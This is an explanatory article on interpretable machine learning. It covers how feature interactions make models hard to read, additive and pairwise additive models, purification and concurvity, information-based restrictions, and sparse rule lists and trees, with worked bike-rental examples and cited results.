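# Making machine learning interpretable: restricting model structure or restricting information about inputs

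## Why interactions make a model hard to understand

Interpretable machine learning studies prediction models that people can understand. To build one, an analyst collects past cases with known outcomes and has a computer search for a formula that predicts each outcome from the facts of the case. Some formulas are short enough to fit on an index card, but others are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular patient got a particular risk score. The oldest remedy is to restrict the form of the formula so that inputs can combine in only a few simple ways. A newer one leaves the form unrestricted but limits how much information the formula gets about each input.

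The fitted formula is the *model*, and each input variable is a *feature*. *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information* (Murphy and Bassett, 2022) tests its method on several data sets, including Bikeshare, which has 12 features describing the date, the time and the weather. The model uses them to predict how many bikes people will rent.

### Effects that add and effects that don't

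Take two models that predict rentals from only two features, the hour and whether it is a working day. The numbers are invented.

| | Model A, 3 p.m. | Model A, 8 a.m. | Model B, 3 p.m. | Model B, 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day off | 300 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Working day | 250 | 150 | 200 | 450 |

In Model A, changing the hour from 3 p.m. to 8 a.m. lowers the predicted rentals by 100 bikes on any day, and changing from a day off to a working day lowers them by 50 at any hour. Each effect can be described without mentioning the other feature. In Model B, the same change in hour lowers the prediction by 200 bikes on a day off but raises it by 250 on a working day, when people commute, so the effect of the hour can't be described without specifying the kind of day. This is called an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on the value of another.

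A *double difference* measures it. Take the effect of the hour on a working day, and subtract the effect of the hour on a day off:

[f(8 a.m., working) − f(3 p.m., working)] − [f(8 a.m., off) − f(3 p.m., off)]

For Model A this is −100 − (−100) = 0. For Model B it is 250 − (−200) = 450. With more than two hours there are more double differences to check, and if all of them are zero, the prediction is a sum of one number for the hour and one for the day. A nonzero double difference is the amount that sum leaves out. In Model B, starting from 300 bikes (day off, 3 p.m.) and subtracting 200 for the early hour and 100 for the working day gives a prediction of zero bikes at the height of the rush hour. The missing 450 comes from the combination of hour and day. *Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's 2025 textbook, does the same arithmetic with house prices. Extra size adds 100,000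 to the price of a house in a bad location and 200,000 in a good one, so the interaction is 100,000.

The textbook chapter *Detecting Interaction Effects* distinguishes interaction from correlation. Afternoons are warmer than mornings, so hour and temperature are correlated, but they interact only if the effect of warmth on rentals changes with the hour. Interactions also depend on the scale of the prediction. Suppose good weather doubles bike rentals and a working day doubles them too, so that there are 100 rentals with neither, 200 with either one and 400 with both. The double difference is 400 − 200 − 200 + 100 = 100 for rentals, but zero for the logarithm of rentals.

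The definition extends to interactions among more than two features. If Model B had a third feature for rain, and the double difference were 450 on dry days but 150 on wet ones, then hour, working day and rain would have a three-way interaction. To describe it, we would have to explain how rain changes the way a working day changes the effect of the hour.

### How fast they multiply

Bikeshare's 12 features make 66 pairs, any of which might interact, and 220 triples. Another of Murphy and Bassett's data sets, MiceProtein, records the levels of 77 proteins in mice, and 77 features make 2,926 pairs and 73,150 triples. If one counts every possible set of features, from the empty set (the constant) to all of them at once, a model with p features has 2ᵖ components, as Molnar explains in *Functional Decomposition*. Each new feature doubles the total, and 12 features already give 4,096. (For ten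 features Molnar prints 90 pairs and 720 triples. Those figures count each set once for every order of its members; the right ones are 45 and 120.)

A fitted model need not use all of these, and most may be close to zero, but someone reading an unrestricted model doesn't know in advance which ones matter. Even a few features can make a model hard to understand if they interact. If the effects of the hour, the working day and the season add, a reader needs three lists with 24 + 2 + 4 = 30 entries in total. If all three interact, the reader needs a table of 24 × 2 × 4 = 192 cells. Plots help up to a point. Schmid (2026), in *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, notes that a line plot can show the effect of one feature and a heat map the joint effect of two, and counts the terms involving three or more features as the less interpretable part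 of a model.

The other half of the difficulty is the reader's limited working memory, the mental store that holds things while a person thinks about them. The psychologist Nelson Cowan, in *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010), puts its limit at three to five meaningful items for young adults. A limit defined by the complexity of the relations involved, which Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) proposed in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, may be more relevant to interactions. Graeme Halford and other colleagues later tested this kind of limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked 30 academics and graduate students, all used to this kind of data, to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. They chose interactions because the variables in one have to be considered together, which makes it hard to split the problem into easier pieces. Accuracy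 and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Their confidence also dropped, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford described a four-way interaction as "relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars".

Thirty people reading bar charts is a small sample, and an analyst with software can view a four-way interaction one slice at a time. Still, the participants were practised readers, and I would not expect a busy doctor or judge to do better.

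Researchers restrict interactions mainly because of limits like these. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the practice to the linear regressions of the early nineteenth century, whose users chose a simple form before they looked at the data. The best-known later examples are additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature. Removing interactions doesn't help much, though, if someone still has to read hundreds of separate effects, so other methods limit the number of features, terms or rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, justifies such sparse models by claiming that people can handle at most 7 ± 2 things at once, an older and higher figure than Cowan's.

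### Building it in or explaining it afterwards

A restriction that is present while the computer fits the model gives *built-in interpretability*. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the general recipe as a minimisation:

average error on the data + C × (penalty for being hard to interpret)

The analyst may also add hard constraints, such as "no interactions". The constant C sets how much error the analyst will accept for a more readable model. The penalty can be anything that suits the field, such as the number of features used.

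The alternative is a *post-hoc explanation*, which describes a model after it has been trained. One post-hoc measure, related to the double difference, is Friedman's H-statistic, which Molnar describes in *Feature Interaction*. For two features, it compares their joint average effect on the prediction with the sum of their separate average effects, and expresses the difference as a share of the variation in the joint effect. A value of zero means no interaction. For one pair of features, the calculation can take 2n² predictions on a data set of n rows, or two million for 1,000 rows. The statistic measures the strength of the interaction but not its shape. Correlated features can also distort it, because the calculation averages over combinations that rarely occur, such as freezing temperatures in July.

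Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The model may fit the world poorly (low predictive accuracy), or the interpretation may describe the model poorly (low descriptive accuracy). Building a restriction into the model improves descriptive accuracy but may reduce predictive accuracy. A post-hoc method leaves the predictions unchanged but may describe the model inaccurately. Rudin thinks that risk is unacceptable when the stakes are high. She argues that an explanation that agreed with the model in every case could replace the model, while one that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and nobody knows which cases those are.

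The two categories are less distinct than their names suggest. Molnar's example in *Methods Overview* is a boosted tree ensemble, a sum of many small decision trees that most people would class as a black box. If every tree is limited to a single split, the ensemble becomes something like an additive model. Restricting a model's form and restricting what it may learn about its inputs both count as built-in, since both act during training.

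### The quarrel over accuracy

In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) made the best-known statement of the claim that interpretability and accuracy trade off: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. Random forests, which take a vote among many trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He thought that having too many terms for a person to follow often helps the machine. With 30 variables, adding their powers and products up to the fourth degree gives about 40,000 features, which makes it easier to find a formula that separates two classes. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

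Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. When the data are structured and the features are meaningful on their own, she writes, complex and simple classifiers often show no significant difference in performance. People who can read a model also find mistakes in their data, which improves the next version. But Rudin, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that extreme sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, a direct reply to Breiman, Rudin (2025) bases her argument on problems with noisy outcomes. She suggests that Breiman saw a trade-off because his simple models were linear formulas and trees that 1980s computers could not properly optimise.

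### Counting what a model learns about a feature

Both sides of that debate mostly consider the form of the model. Restricting how much a model learns about a feature requires a unit to measure it, which information theory provides.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. For a variable whose values have probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. (Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats.) Seven equally likely days of the week have an entropy of log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, and a model that receives the exact day receives all of it.

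Now suppose the model receives only a flag for weekend or weekday. *Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another:

I(day; flag) = H(day) − H(day | flag)

A "weekend" flag leaves two possible days, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A "weekday" flag leaves five, which is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Weighted by how often each flag occurs, the remaining uncertainty is 2/7 × 1 + 5/7 × 2.32, or about 1.944 bits. Identifying the day takes log₂ 7, or about 2.807 bits, so the flag carries 2.807 − 1.944 = 0.863 bits, less than a third of the total. If noise flips the flag one time in ten, it no longer reliably shows whether the day is on a weekend, and it carries only about 0.44 bits.

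The same formula, applied to a feature and the outcome, measures how much information the hour gives about rentals. In both uses, the number of bits doesn't show which values are being distinguished. Distinguishing Tuesday and Thursday from the other five days also gives 0.863 bits, but is probably useless for predicting bike rentals. To understand this kind of model, a reader has to see both how many bits it uses and which values it can tell apart.

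We can restrict how a model combines its inputs or restrict the information about those inputs, and Model B illustrates the difference. A model that allows no interactions cannot reproduce Model B. When the four cases are equally common, the additive model with the smallest squared error is off by 112.5 bikes in each case, a quarter of the double difference. But the reader can see the whole additive model as two short lists.

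Restricting what the model learns about each input can preserve the 450. Murphy and Bassett's method, the distributed information bottleneck, compresses each feature separately, penalizes the model for the total information that gets through, and lets a neural network combine the results in any way. In the cleanest case, the hour might shrink to three groups and the season to two, which with the working day leaves 12 combinations instead of 192. Two hours in the same group then get the same prediction for any given day and season, and a reader can check which hours those are. The reader can't see how the network turns the remaining distinctions into a number of bikes, a limitation Murphy and Bassett accept so that the model can be complex.

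## Additive models and limited interactions

An additive model gives every feature a function of its own and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Here E[y] is the average outcome the model predicts for a case with feature values x₁ to x_p, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a *shape function*, a curve whose shape is learned from the data. Statisticians call this a generalized additive model. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced it in the 1980s, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) recounts.

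The *link function* g sets the scale on which the contributions add. For bike rentals, g can leave the prediction unchanged, so every contribution is a number of bikes. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, analysts normally use the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, a contribution of +0.69 doubles the odds, whatever the values of the other features. The change in probability depends on the starting probability, since doubling the odds raises a 50% risk to 67% but a 1% risk only to 2%. A model that is additive in log-odds therefore has interactions on the probability scale.

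Software usually shifts each curve so that it averages zero over the data, which makes β₀ the average prediction. Model A, the invented bike model without interactions, then predicts 225 bikes, plus 50 at 3 p.m. or minus 50 at 8 a.m., plus 25 on a day off or minus 25 on a working day. The height of the hour's curve at 8 a.m. is the hour's whole contribution to any 8 a.m. prediction, and the difference between two heights is the exact change in the prediction when only the hour changes. If the curve for temperature rises throughout, warmer weather raises the prediction in every case, including those nobody has checked. It is hard to establish anything similar by inspecting a neural network.

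### Main effects, pairs, triples

An additive model is the beginning of a longer sum. The *functional ANOVA* (short for analysis of variance) writes any prediction function F as

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼₖ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) + …

with a constant, a *main effect* for each feature, a term for each pair, a term for each triple, and so on up to one term that contains all the features. An additive model stops after the main effects. A *pairwise additive model*, which many papers abbreviate to GA²M, also keeps some of the pairs. The variation in the omitted terms determines how much accuracy is lost.

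An additive model with pair terms needs a rule for dividing effects among its terms, because a function of two features can contain a function of one. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard rule that each term must average to zero along each of its own features, with every case weighted by how common it is. A pair term then contains nothing that a main effect could express, and the decomposition is unique unless the features are degenerate (for example, if one is an exact copy of another).

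Model B, where the hour and the kind of day interact, is an example. If its four cases are equally common, the average prediction is 262.5 bikes. The 8 a.m. predictions average 275, so the main effect of 8 a.m. is +12.5. The working-day predictions average 325, so the main effect of a working day is +62.5. Adding both main effects to the overall average gives 337.5 bikes for 8 a.m. on a working day. The model actually predicts 450, so the pair term is +112.5.

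### Three ways to fit the curves

The oldest method uses *splines*, smooth curves made by joining short polynomial pieces. The computer fits them by *backfitting*. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure briefly. Every curve can start flat. The computer takes one feature, say the hour, subtracts the contributions of all the other features from the observed rentals, and fits a spline to what remains, the *residuals*. It then does the same for temperature, using the new hour curve, and then for humidity, and repeats the cycle until the curves stop changing. A penalty on bends makes each curve less likely to follow noise.

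An *explainable boosting machine* builds its curves from decision trees. Boosting means fitting many small models in sequence, each to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. An ordinary boosted tree can split on the hour and then on the working day, which creates an interaction. *InterpretML* (2019), which presents the explainable boosting machine as part of a software package, restricts the procedure to one feature at a time. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the loop:

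1. Grow a shallow tree on the first feature alone.
2. Add a small fraction of its output to that feature's curve, and recalculate the residuals.
3. Do the same for the next feature. After the last feature, return to the first.

The steps are so small that the order of the features hardly matters. At the end, the software adds all the trees for the hour into a lookup table with one number for each range of hours. The curve is therefore piecewise constant, like a staircase, as *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) points out. To make a prediction, the software looks up one number per feature and adds these numbers.

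*Neural Additive Models* (2020) replaces the trees with neural networks, one for each feature, and each network receives only its own feature. The model adds the networks' outputs, and backpropagation, the standard training method for neural networks, adjusts all the networks together to reduce the error of the sum. The networks can produce almost any curve, but *Interpretable Machine Learning with an Ensemble of Gradient Boosting Machines* (2020) notes that large networks may overfit a small data set and small ones may be unable to produce the right shape.

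All three methods fit the same formula, but their plots look different for reasons unrelated to the data. A spline will smooth over a real jump, and boosted trees will add small steps to a smooth relationship. Someone who sees a sudden step at age 65 should therefore check which method was used, since the step may not be in the data.

### Choosing the pairs

Explainable boosting machines choose which pairs of features to include with an algorithm called FAST. The software first fits the main effects, so that they explain as much as they can. FAST then ranks every possible pair by how much it would reduce the remaining error. The software keeps the top-ranked pairs and uses boosting to fit a surface to each, which the reader sees as a heat map. GAMI-Net, a neural version, narrows the search by considering a pair only if it has already selected at least one of the two main effects, so it can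 miss two features that matter only in combination.

The analyst decides how many pairs to keep. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) says the default is the top 10 and that a model with hundreds or thousands of terms is much less transparent. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, used a newer default, "5x", which keeps five times as many pairs as there are features. With 12 features, that would be 60 of the 66 possible pairs. The software can also fit three-way terms, but according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* it leaves them out of its overall plots.

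### The same predictions, different plots

Once a model has pair terms, its main effects can become ambiguous. Here are three ways of writing Model B.

| | Measured from day off, 3 p.m. | Everything in the pair | Functional ANOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 300 | 0 | 262.5 |
| 3 p.m. | 0 | 0 | −12.5 |
| 8 a.m. | −200 | 0 | +12.5 |
| Day off | 0 | 0 | −62.5 |
| Working day | −100 | 0 | +62.5 |
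| Pair: day off, 3 p.m. | 0 | 300 | +112.5 |
| Pair: day off, 8 a.m. | 0 | 100 | −112.5 |
| Pair: working day, 3 p.m. | 0 | 200 | −112.5 |
| Pair: working day, 8 a.m. | +450 | 450 | +112.5 |

Each column gives the same four predictions. But when the main effects are plotted, working days appear to reduce rentals by 100 in the first column, have no effect in the second, and increase rentals by 125 in the third. An analyst who looked only at the main effects could reach any of these conclusions about the same model.

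Lengerich and colleagues fix this by *purification*, which moves any average out of a pair term and into the main effects. In the first column, the pair term on working days is 0 at 3 p.m. and 450 at 8 a.m., an average of 225. Purification subtracts 225 from both entries and adds it to the working-day effect, which changes from −100 to +125. The pair entries for working days are now −225 and +225. The pair term then averages −112.5 over the two kinds of day at 3 p.m. and +112.5 at 8 a.m. Purification moves these averages into the effects of the hour in the same way, then moves the average of each main effect into the constant. The third column shows the result, and every prediction is unchanged. One pass is enough when all combinations are equally common. Otherwise the computer repeats the passes, and Lengerich and colleagues prove that the procedure converges quickly.

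The result of purification depends on how common each case is, because it relies on averages. The third column assumes that days off are as common as working days. If five days in seven are working days, the average effect of moving from 3 p.m. to 8 a.m. is about +121 bikes instead of +25, but the double difference is still 450. A plot of a main effect therefore needs a label with the population the software averaged over.

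Purification can cause large changes in models trained on real data. Lengerich and colleagues predicted house prices in California using boosted trees with two levels of splits, which have no built-in preference for main effects. Before purification, the heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artefact, which came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. Explainable boosting machines need less correction because they fit main effects first. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification barely altered the curve for age but clearly altered the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measurement that appeared in many interactions. Some purified curves were also rougher than the originals because the pair terms had been hiding noise.

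### When features are correlated

Purification separates the effect of a pair from the effects of single features. It cannot determine how to divide an effect between two main effects, and correlated features make that division uncertain even in a model with no pairs. Suppose rentals rise by 2 bikes for each degree of warmth, and the data contain two thermometer readings that are equal in every row. A model with slopes of 2 on the first reading and 0 on the second predicts perfectly, but so do models with slopes of 1 and 1 or 7 and −5. In the last model, the plot for the second reading shows rentals falling as the weather gets warmer.

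*Concurvity* occurs when a set of curves, not all zero, adds up to a constant over the data. Adding that set to the model would change the plots but not the predictions. Near-concurvity, where the sum is almost constant, has a similar but milder effect. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, show that concurvity can arise between features whose ordinary correlation is zero. They drew x₁ from a normal distribution centred on zero and set x₂ to the absolute value of x₁, so a curve applied to x₁ can duplicate x₂ exactly. Their neural additive model learned two curves with a correlation of 0.92.

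They also trained neural additive models on the California housing data from 60 random starting points. The importance of correlated features, such as latitude and longitude, varied widely between runs, and the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out. A spline model also had wide uncertainty bands.

To reduce concurvity, Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training error equal to the average absolute correlation between the contributions of each pair of features. If no two contributions are correlated, concurvity is impossible. On the housing data, the penalty cut this average from about 0.2 to 0.05, while the validation error rose from 0.59 to 0.66. They describe the loss of accuracy as insignificant, which seems generous when the error rose by more than 10%.

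The penalty barely changed the curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other features. When two features are correlated, the penalty tends to keep one and flatten the curve of the other. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, training was more likely to keep the feature that determined the outcome, but when the two features were identical the choice was arbitrary. *InterpretML* makes the related claim that explainable boosting machines reduce the effects of correlation by taking the features in rotation. With two identical thermometers, small alternating steps would give slopes of about 1 and 1 on every run, but the data support slopes of 2 and 0 equally well. Refitting a model several times will expose unstable curves, though a stable curve may still attribute an effect to the wrong feature.

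### New methods that loosen the restriction

Several recent methods let additive models contain more complicated interactions. Jia and colleagues keep the usual model and change how they choose its interaction terms. Their method, TabDistill, consults a *tabular foundation model*, a large neural network trained in advance on many tables. The one they mainly use, TabPFN, learned from synthetic tables only, and it makes predictions for a new data set without further training. TabDistill has four steps:

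1. Give TabPFN the data set.
2. For each row, hide different combinations of features and record how the predictions change. An algorithm called SPEX uses these changes to find a small set of interactions that accounts for them.
3. Count how often each interaction appears across the rows, and keep the most frequent.
4. Fit an explainable boosting machine with those interactions as its extra terms.

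TabDistill loosens the structural restriction because its terms can involve three features, while FAST finds only pairs. In a data set of used Fiat 500 cars, TabDistill selected longitude, latitude and model type together, and the prices of sport models did follow a different geographical pattern from those of other models. The reader needs a separate map for each model type to see this term.

Jia and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing terms on 79 small data sets and ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 9. With a single interaction term, TabDistill had an average rank of 1.82 for absolute error on the regression tasks, against 3.56 for FAST. With eight terms, the ranks were 4.23 and 4.91. On the classification tasks, they used AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, and FAST did slightly better than TabDistill with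 five or six terms. Ranks don't show how large the improvements were, and seven of the nine methods were versions of TabDistill. The results suggest that a foundation model is a good way to choose interactions when the reader will accept only one or two, but there is less reason to use it when eight are allowed.

A *conditionally additive local model*, or CALM, gives a feature several curves and uses the other features to choose between them. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) writes it as

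g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ^(r)(xᵢ)

where r is the number of the curve that applies to feature i in this case. On the bike-sharing data, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m. it contributes +246 bikes on a working day and −122 on a day off.

To find the conditions, the algorithm first trains an unrestricted model (boosted trees, by default). It varies one feature at a time and records how the prediction changes in different cases. If the changes differ between cases, the feature interacts with at least one other feature, and the algorithm fits a small decision tree that uses simple conditions, such as "working day", to group cases with similar changes. It keeps only the trees that noticeably improve the match to the unrestricted model, then fits one curve per group to the actual data. By default, the trees have up to two levels of conditions, so a feature has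 at most four curves and can take part in three-way interactions.

In one of three simulations, the curve for one feature switched according to the signs of two others. CALM explained 99% of the variance, compared with 71% for a pairwise additive model and 48% for an additive model. In another, the outcome depended on a smooth product of two features, and the pairwise model was slightly ahead, with 97% against 96%. On 24 real data sets, CALM never did worse than an additive explainable boosting machine and did better on 11. Compared with the pairwise version, it did better on one data set, tied on 12 and did worse on 11, including eight of the 14 regression tasks. The abstract calls CALM's accuracy "broadly comparable" to that of pairwise models, which is a stretch for regression. In return, CALM adds about eight curves to an additive model, while the pairwise machine adds about 15 heat maps.

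Its plots don't always show the full effect of changing a feature. In the bike model, temperature has one curve for hours up to 6 a.m. and another from 7 a.m. on, and the year's curve switches in a similar way. Changing the hour from 6 to 7 therefore raises the prediction by between 36 and 334 bikes more than the hour's own curve shows. A dotted line on the plot marks the place. The ambiguity of pair terms also remains. The interaction between hour and working day could appear as two curves for the hour, or as an effect of the working day that changes with the hour. The selection step keeps whichever matches better, and the figure of +246 depends on that choice. When the researchers refitted the model on five overlapping parts of each data set, 71% of features had the same conditions every time.

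Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, go furthest in allowing interactions. Their NAMformer combines a curve for each feature with a transformer, a type of neural network, which receives all the features and can combine them freely. The transformer could absorb every main effect and leave the curves flat. To prevent this, training randomly switches off terms, so that each curve sometimes has to predict the outcome on its own. This pushes the curve towards the average outcome at each value of its feature. For temperature, that average includes the effects of everything else that is typical of warm days. The transformer's contribution is not plotted, so only part of this full-complexity model is readable. Because the transformer also receives temperature, a rising temperature curve no longer guarantees that warmth raises the prediction.

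### New methods that tighten it

Other researchers think existing additive models are already too complicated. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) uses explainable boosting machines, but cautions that expert knowledge may not justify the patterns in their plots. Koike similarly objects to heat maps with irregular contours and sharp local fluctuations. He limits each pair surface to a single smooth hill or hollow, a two-dimensional bell curve whose sides may differ in steepness. Eight numbers describe it: one for the height, two for the position of the centre, one for the tilt and four for the widths. The model has no separate main effects, though a surface can end up using the same feature twice, which reduces it to a curve.

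Each input to a surface starts as a weighted mixture of all the features, and training gradually shifts the weight onto a single feature. Because the result depends on the random starting values, Koike trains the model ten times and keeps the version with the lowest training error. In his Titanic example, the model predicts who survived using three surfaces and a constant. One surface raises the prediction for women in first class, another lowers it for older passengers in third class, and the third raises it by a smaller amount for women travelling without siblings or a spouse.

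These bivariate additive models (BAMs) still let inputs combine in pairs, which an additive model does not, but they restrict the allowed shapes much more. Koike's scores on six data sets reflect both differences. In the table, lower error is better in the first three columns, and higher AUROC is better in the last three.

| | California housing | Bike sharing | Wine quality | Titanic | Adult income | Diabetes |
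|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive explainable boosting machine | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 | 0.857 | 0.928 | 0.829 |
| BAM with 15 surfaces | 0.589 | 66.0 | 0.721 | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.824 |
| Pairwise explainable boosting machine | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.831 |

On bike sharing, where the hour and the working day interact strongly, BAM's error is a third lower than the additive model's. Its small lead on the Titanic data is well within the variation between test runs. On the other four data sets it does worse than the additive model. Simple surfaces seem to work well when a few strong interactions dominate, and to reduce accuracy somewhat otherwise.

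*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) restricts the shape functions themselves by building each one from rules about a single feature. For classification, the method tests possible cutoffs at the low and high ends of a numerical feature and keeps at most one at each end. The feature adds a fixed amount to the score if its value is beyond a cutoff, and nothing otherwise. In data on patients with a liver disease, one rule was "bilirubin of at least 5.94 mg/dL". Of the 62 patients who met it, 58.1% had the most advanced stage, compared with 35.0% of all patients. The upper limit of the normal range is 1.2 mg/dL, and Zhao and Welsch warn against using such cutoffs for diagnosis. For regression, a shape function may also include a straight-line trend whose slope changes beyond a cutoff.

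An additive explainable boosting machine had a higher AUROC than FlagGAM in all nine of Zhao and Welsch's standard comparisons, though often only slightly. It scored 0.855 against 0.848 on a diabetes data set, and 0.792 against 0.775 on German credit records. FlagGAM's performance dropped less when data were missing. In FlagGAM, a missing value meets no cutoff and so adds nothing to a case's score. When Zhao and Welsch deleted half the entries in the test cases of three data sets, FlagGAM's AUROC fell by an average of 0.039, and the boosting machine's by 0.052. Because the boosting machine had started higher, the two ended nearly tied. Subtracting each drop from the original AUROC gives averages of about 0.825 for FlagGAM and 0.822 for the boosting machine.

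## Sparse models, rules and scoring systems

An additive model of MiceProtein, the data set with 77 protein levels, would have 77 curves to read. Sparse models restrict the number of features, terms or rules instead.

To find the best few features, a computer could fit a model to every possible set of them, but 77 features have 2⁷⁷ sets, or about 1.5 × 10²³. The problem is NP-hard even for linear regression, as Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, point out, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. The *lasso*, which Robert Tibshirani published in 1996, replaces the count of features with a penalty that is easier to minimise. It is a linear regression whose coefficients β minimise

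½ × (average squared error) + λ × (|β₁| + … + |β_p|)

The effect is easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Each unit that a coefficient moves away from zero then adds λ to the penalty and reduces the error term by at most the size of the coefficient that ordinary regression would give. If that size is less than λ, the penalty grows faster than the error falls, so the lasso leaves the coefficient at exactly zero. It moves every other coefficient towards zero by λ. With λ = 1, ordinary coefficients of 5, 2 and 0.3 become 4, 1 and 0.

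The drop from 5 to 4 is an unwanted side effect. Removing the feature with a coefficient of 2 as well requires raising λ to 2, which shrinks the largest coefficient to 3. Rudin, Chen and colleagues warn that this bias becomes severe in very sparse models. A common remedy is to use the lasso only to choose the features, then refit the model without the penalty.

### Rules for one patient

A *rule list* is an ordered series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies determines the prediction. Here is an invented list for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. BMI is body mass index.

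1. If the patient is 60 or older and has hypertension, predict apnoea.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is a man with a BMI of 30 or more, predict apnoea.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has a BMI of 40 or more, predict apnoea.
4. Otherwise, predict no apnoea.

None of the first three rules applies to a 64-year-old woman with a BMI of 34 and normal blood pressure, so the prediction is no apnoea. If she developed hypertension, rule 1 would apply and the prediction would change. Hypertension would make no difference for a 50-year-old woman with the same BMI, so age and hypertension interact.

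The order of the rules also creates conditions that are easy to overlook. Rule 3 doesn't mention sex, but any man with a BMI of 40 or more has already met rule 2, so rule 3 applies only to women.

A *decision tree* arranges its conditions in branches, and each path ends in a *leaf* that holds a prediction. Every rule list is a decision tree, and every tree can become a rule list with one rule per path. In a tree of depth k, each path has at most k conditions. The tree's output is a sum over its leaves, where each term is the leaf's prediction multiplied by the conditions on its path (1 if true, 0 if false). Each term involves at most k features, so the tree can contain interactions among at most k features.

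Model B, the invented bike model with an interaction, needs a tree of depth two. The tree splits on the kind of day and then on the hour, and its four leaves reproduce the model's four predictions. A tree of depth four can contain four-way interactions, the level at which readers in Halford's graph experiment became much less accurate. Limiting a tree's size therefore limits how many interactions it has but doesn't exclude them.

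Trees are inefficient when the effects of features add up without interacting. Model A, which has no interactions, also needs four leaves as a tree. If ten yes-or-no features each add a separate amount to a prediction, an additive model needs ten numbers and a constant, but a tree must check all ten features on every path, which takes 1,024 leaves. Rudin, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend trees and rules mainly for categorical data with complicated interactions.

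### Proving that no better list exists

Most software builds decision trees greedily. It chooses the split that looks best, then does the same within each half, and never goes back to correct an early mistake. On Monk 2, a classic test problem, Rudin, Chen and colleagues show a greedy tree with 16 leaves that was right on 69.44% of test cases. The program GOSDT, which optimises the tree as a whole, produced one with nine leaves that was right on 73.15%.

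Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, do the same for rule lists. Their program, CORELS, finds the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per rule, an extra rule must reduce the error by more than one percentage point to be worth adding. Even before searching, we know that each rule in the best list must decide at least 1% of the cases, because deleting a rule reduces the penalty by 0.01 and can add errors only among the cases it decided. The best list also can't have more than 50 rules, because predicting the more common outcome for everyone uses no rules and has an error of at most 0.5, while the penalty for 51 rules alone is 0.51. For trees, the penalty usually counts leaves instead of rules.

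There are still far too many candidates to check one by one. About 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four are possible with only 20 yes-or-no features, according to a figure quoted by Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*. *Branch-and-bound* search eliminates most candidates in large groups. For rule lists it works as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Keep the best complete list found so far. Say it has three rules and misclassifies 12% of cases, for a score of 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15.
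2. Take the beginning of another list, and count only the errors on cases that its rules already decide. Say it has two rules, whose errors amount to 14% of all cases. Its score is at least 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16.
3. Adding rules at the end can't correct those errors, because the first rule that applies makes the prediction. Every list that begins with these two rules therefore scores at least 0.16, and the program discards them all.
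4. If the minimum had been below 0.15, the program would have scored the short list, extended it by each remaining rule in turn, and added the longer lists to the queue.

With 100 candidate rules, step 3 eliminates 98 lists of three rules, 9,506 lists of four and 912,576 lists of five. When the queue is empty, the program has either scored or excluded every possible list, so the best one it has found is optimal. CORELS also uses several other bounds. For example, if it finds the same rules in different orders, it extends only the best order. On data with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, it generally finds the best list in seconds and proves it is optimal within about ten minutes.

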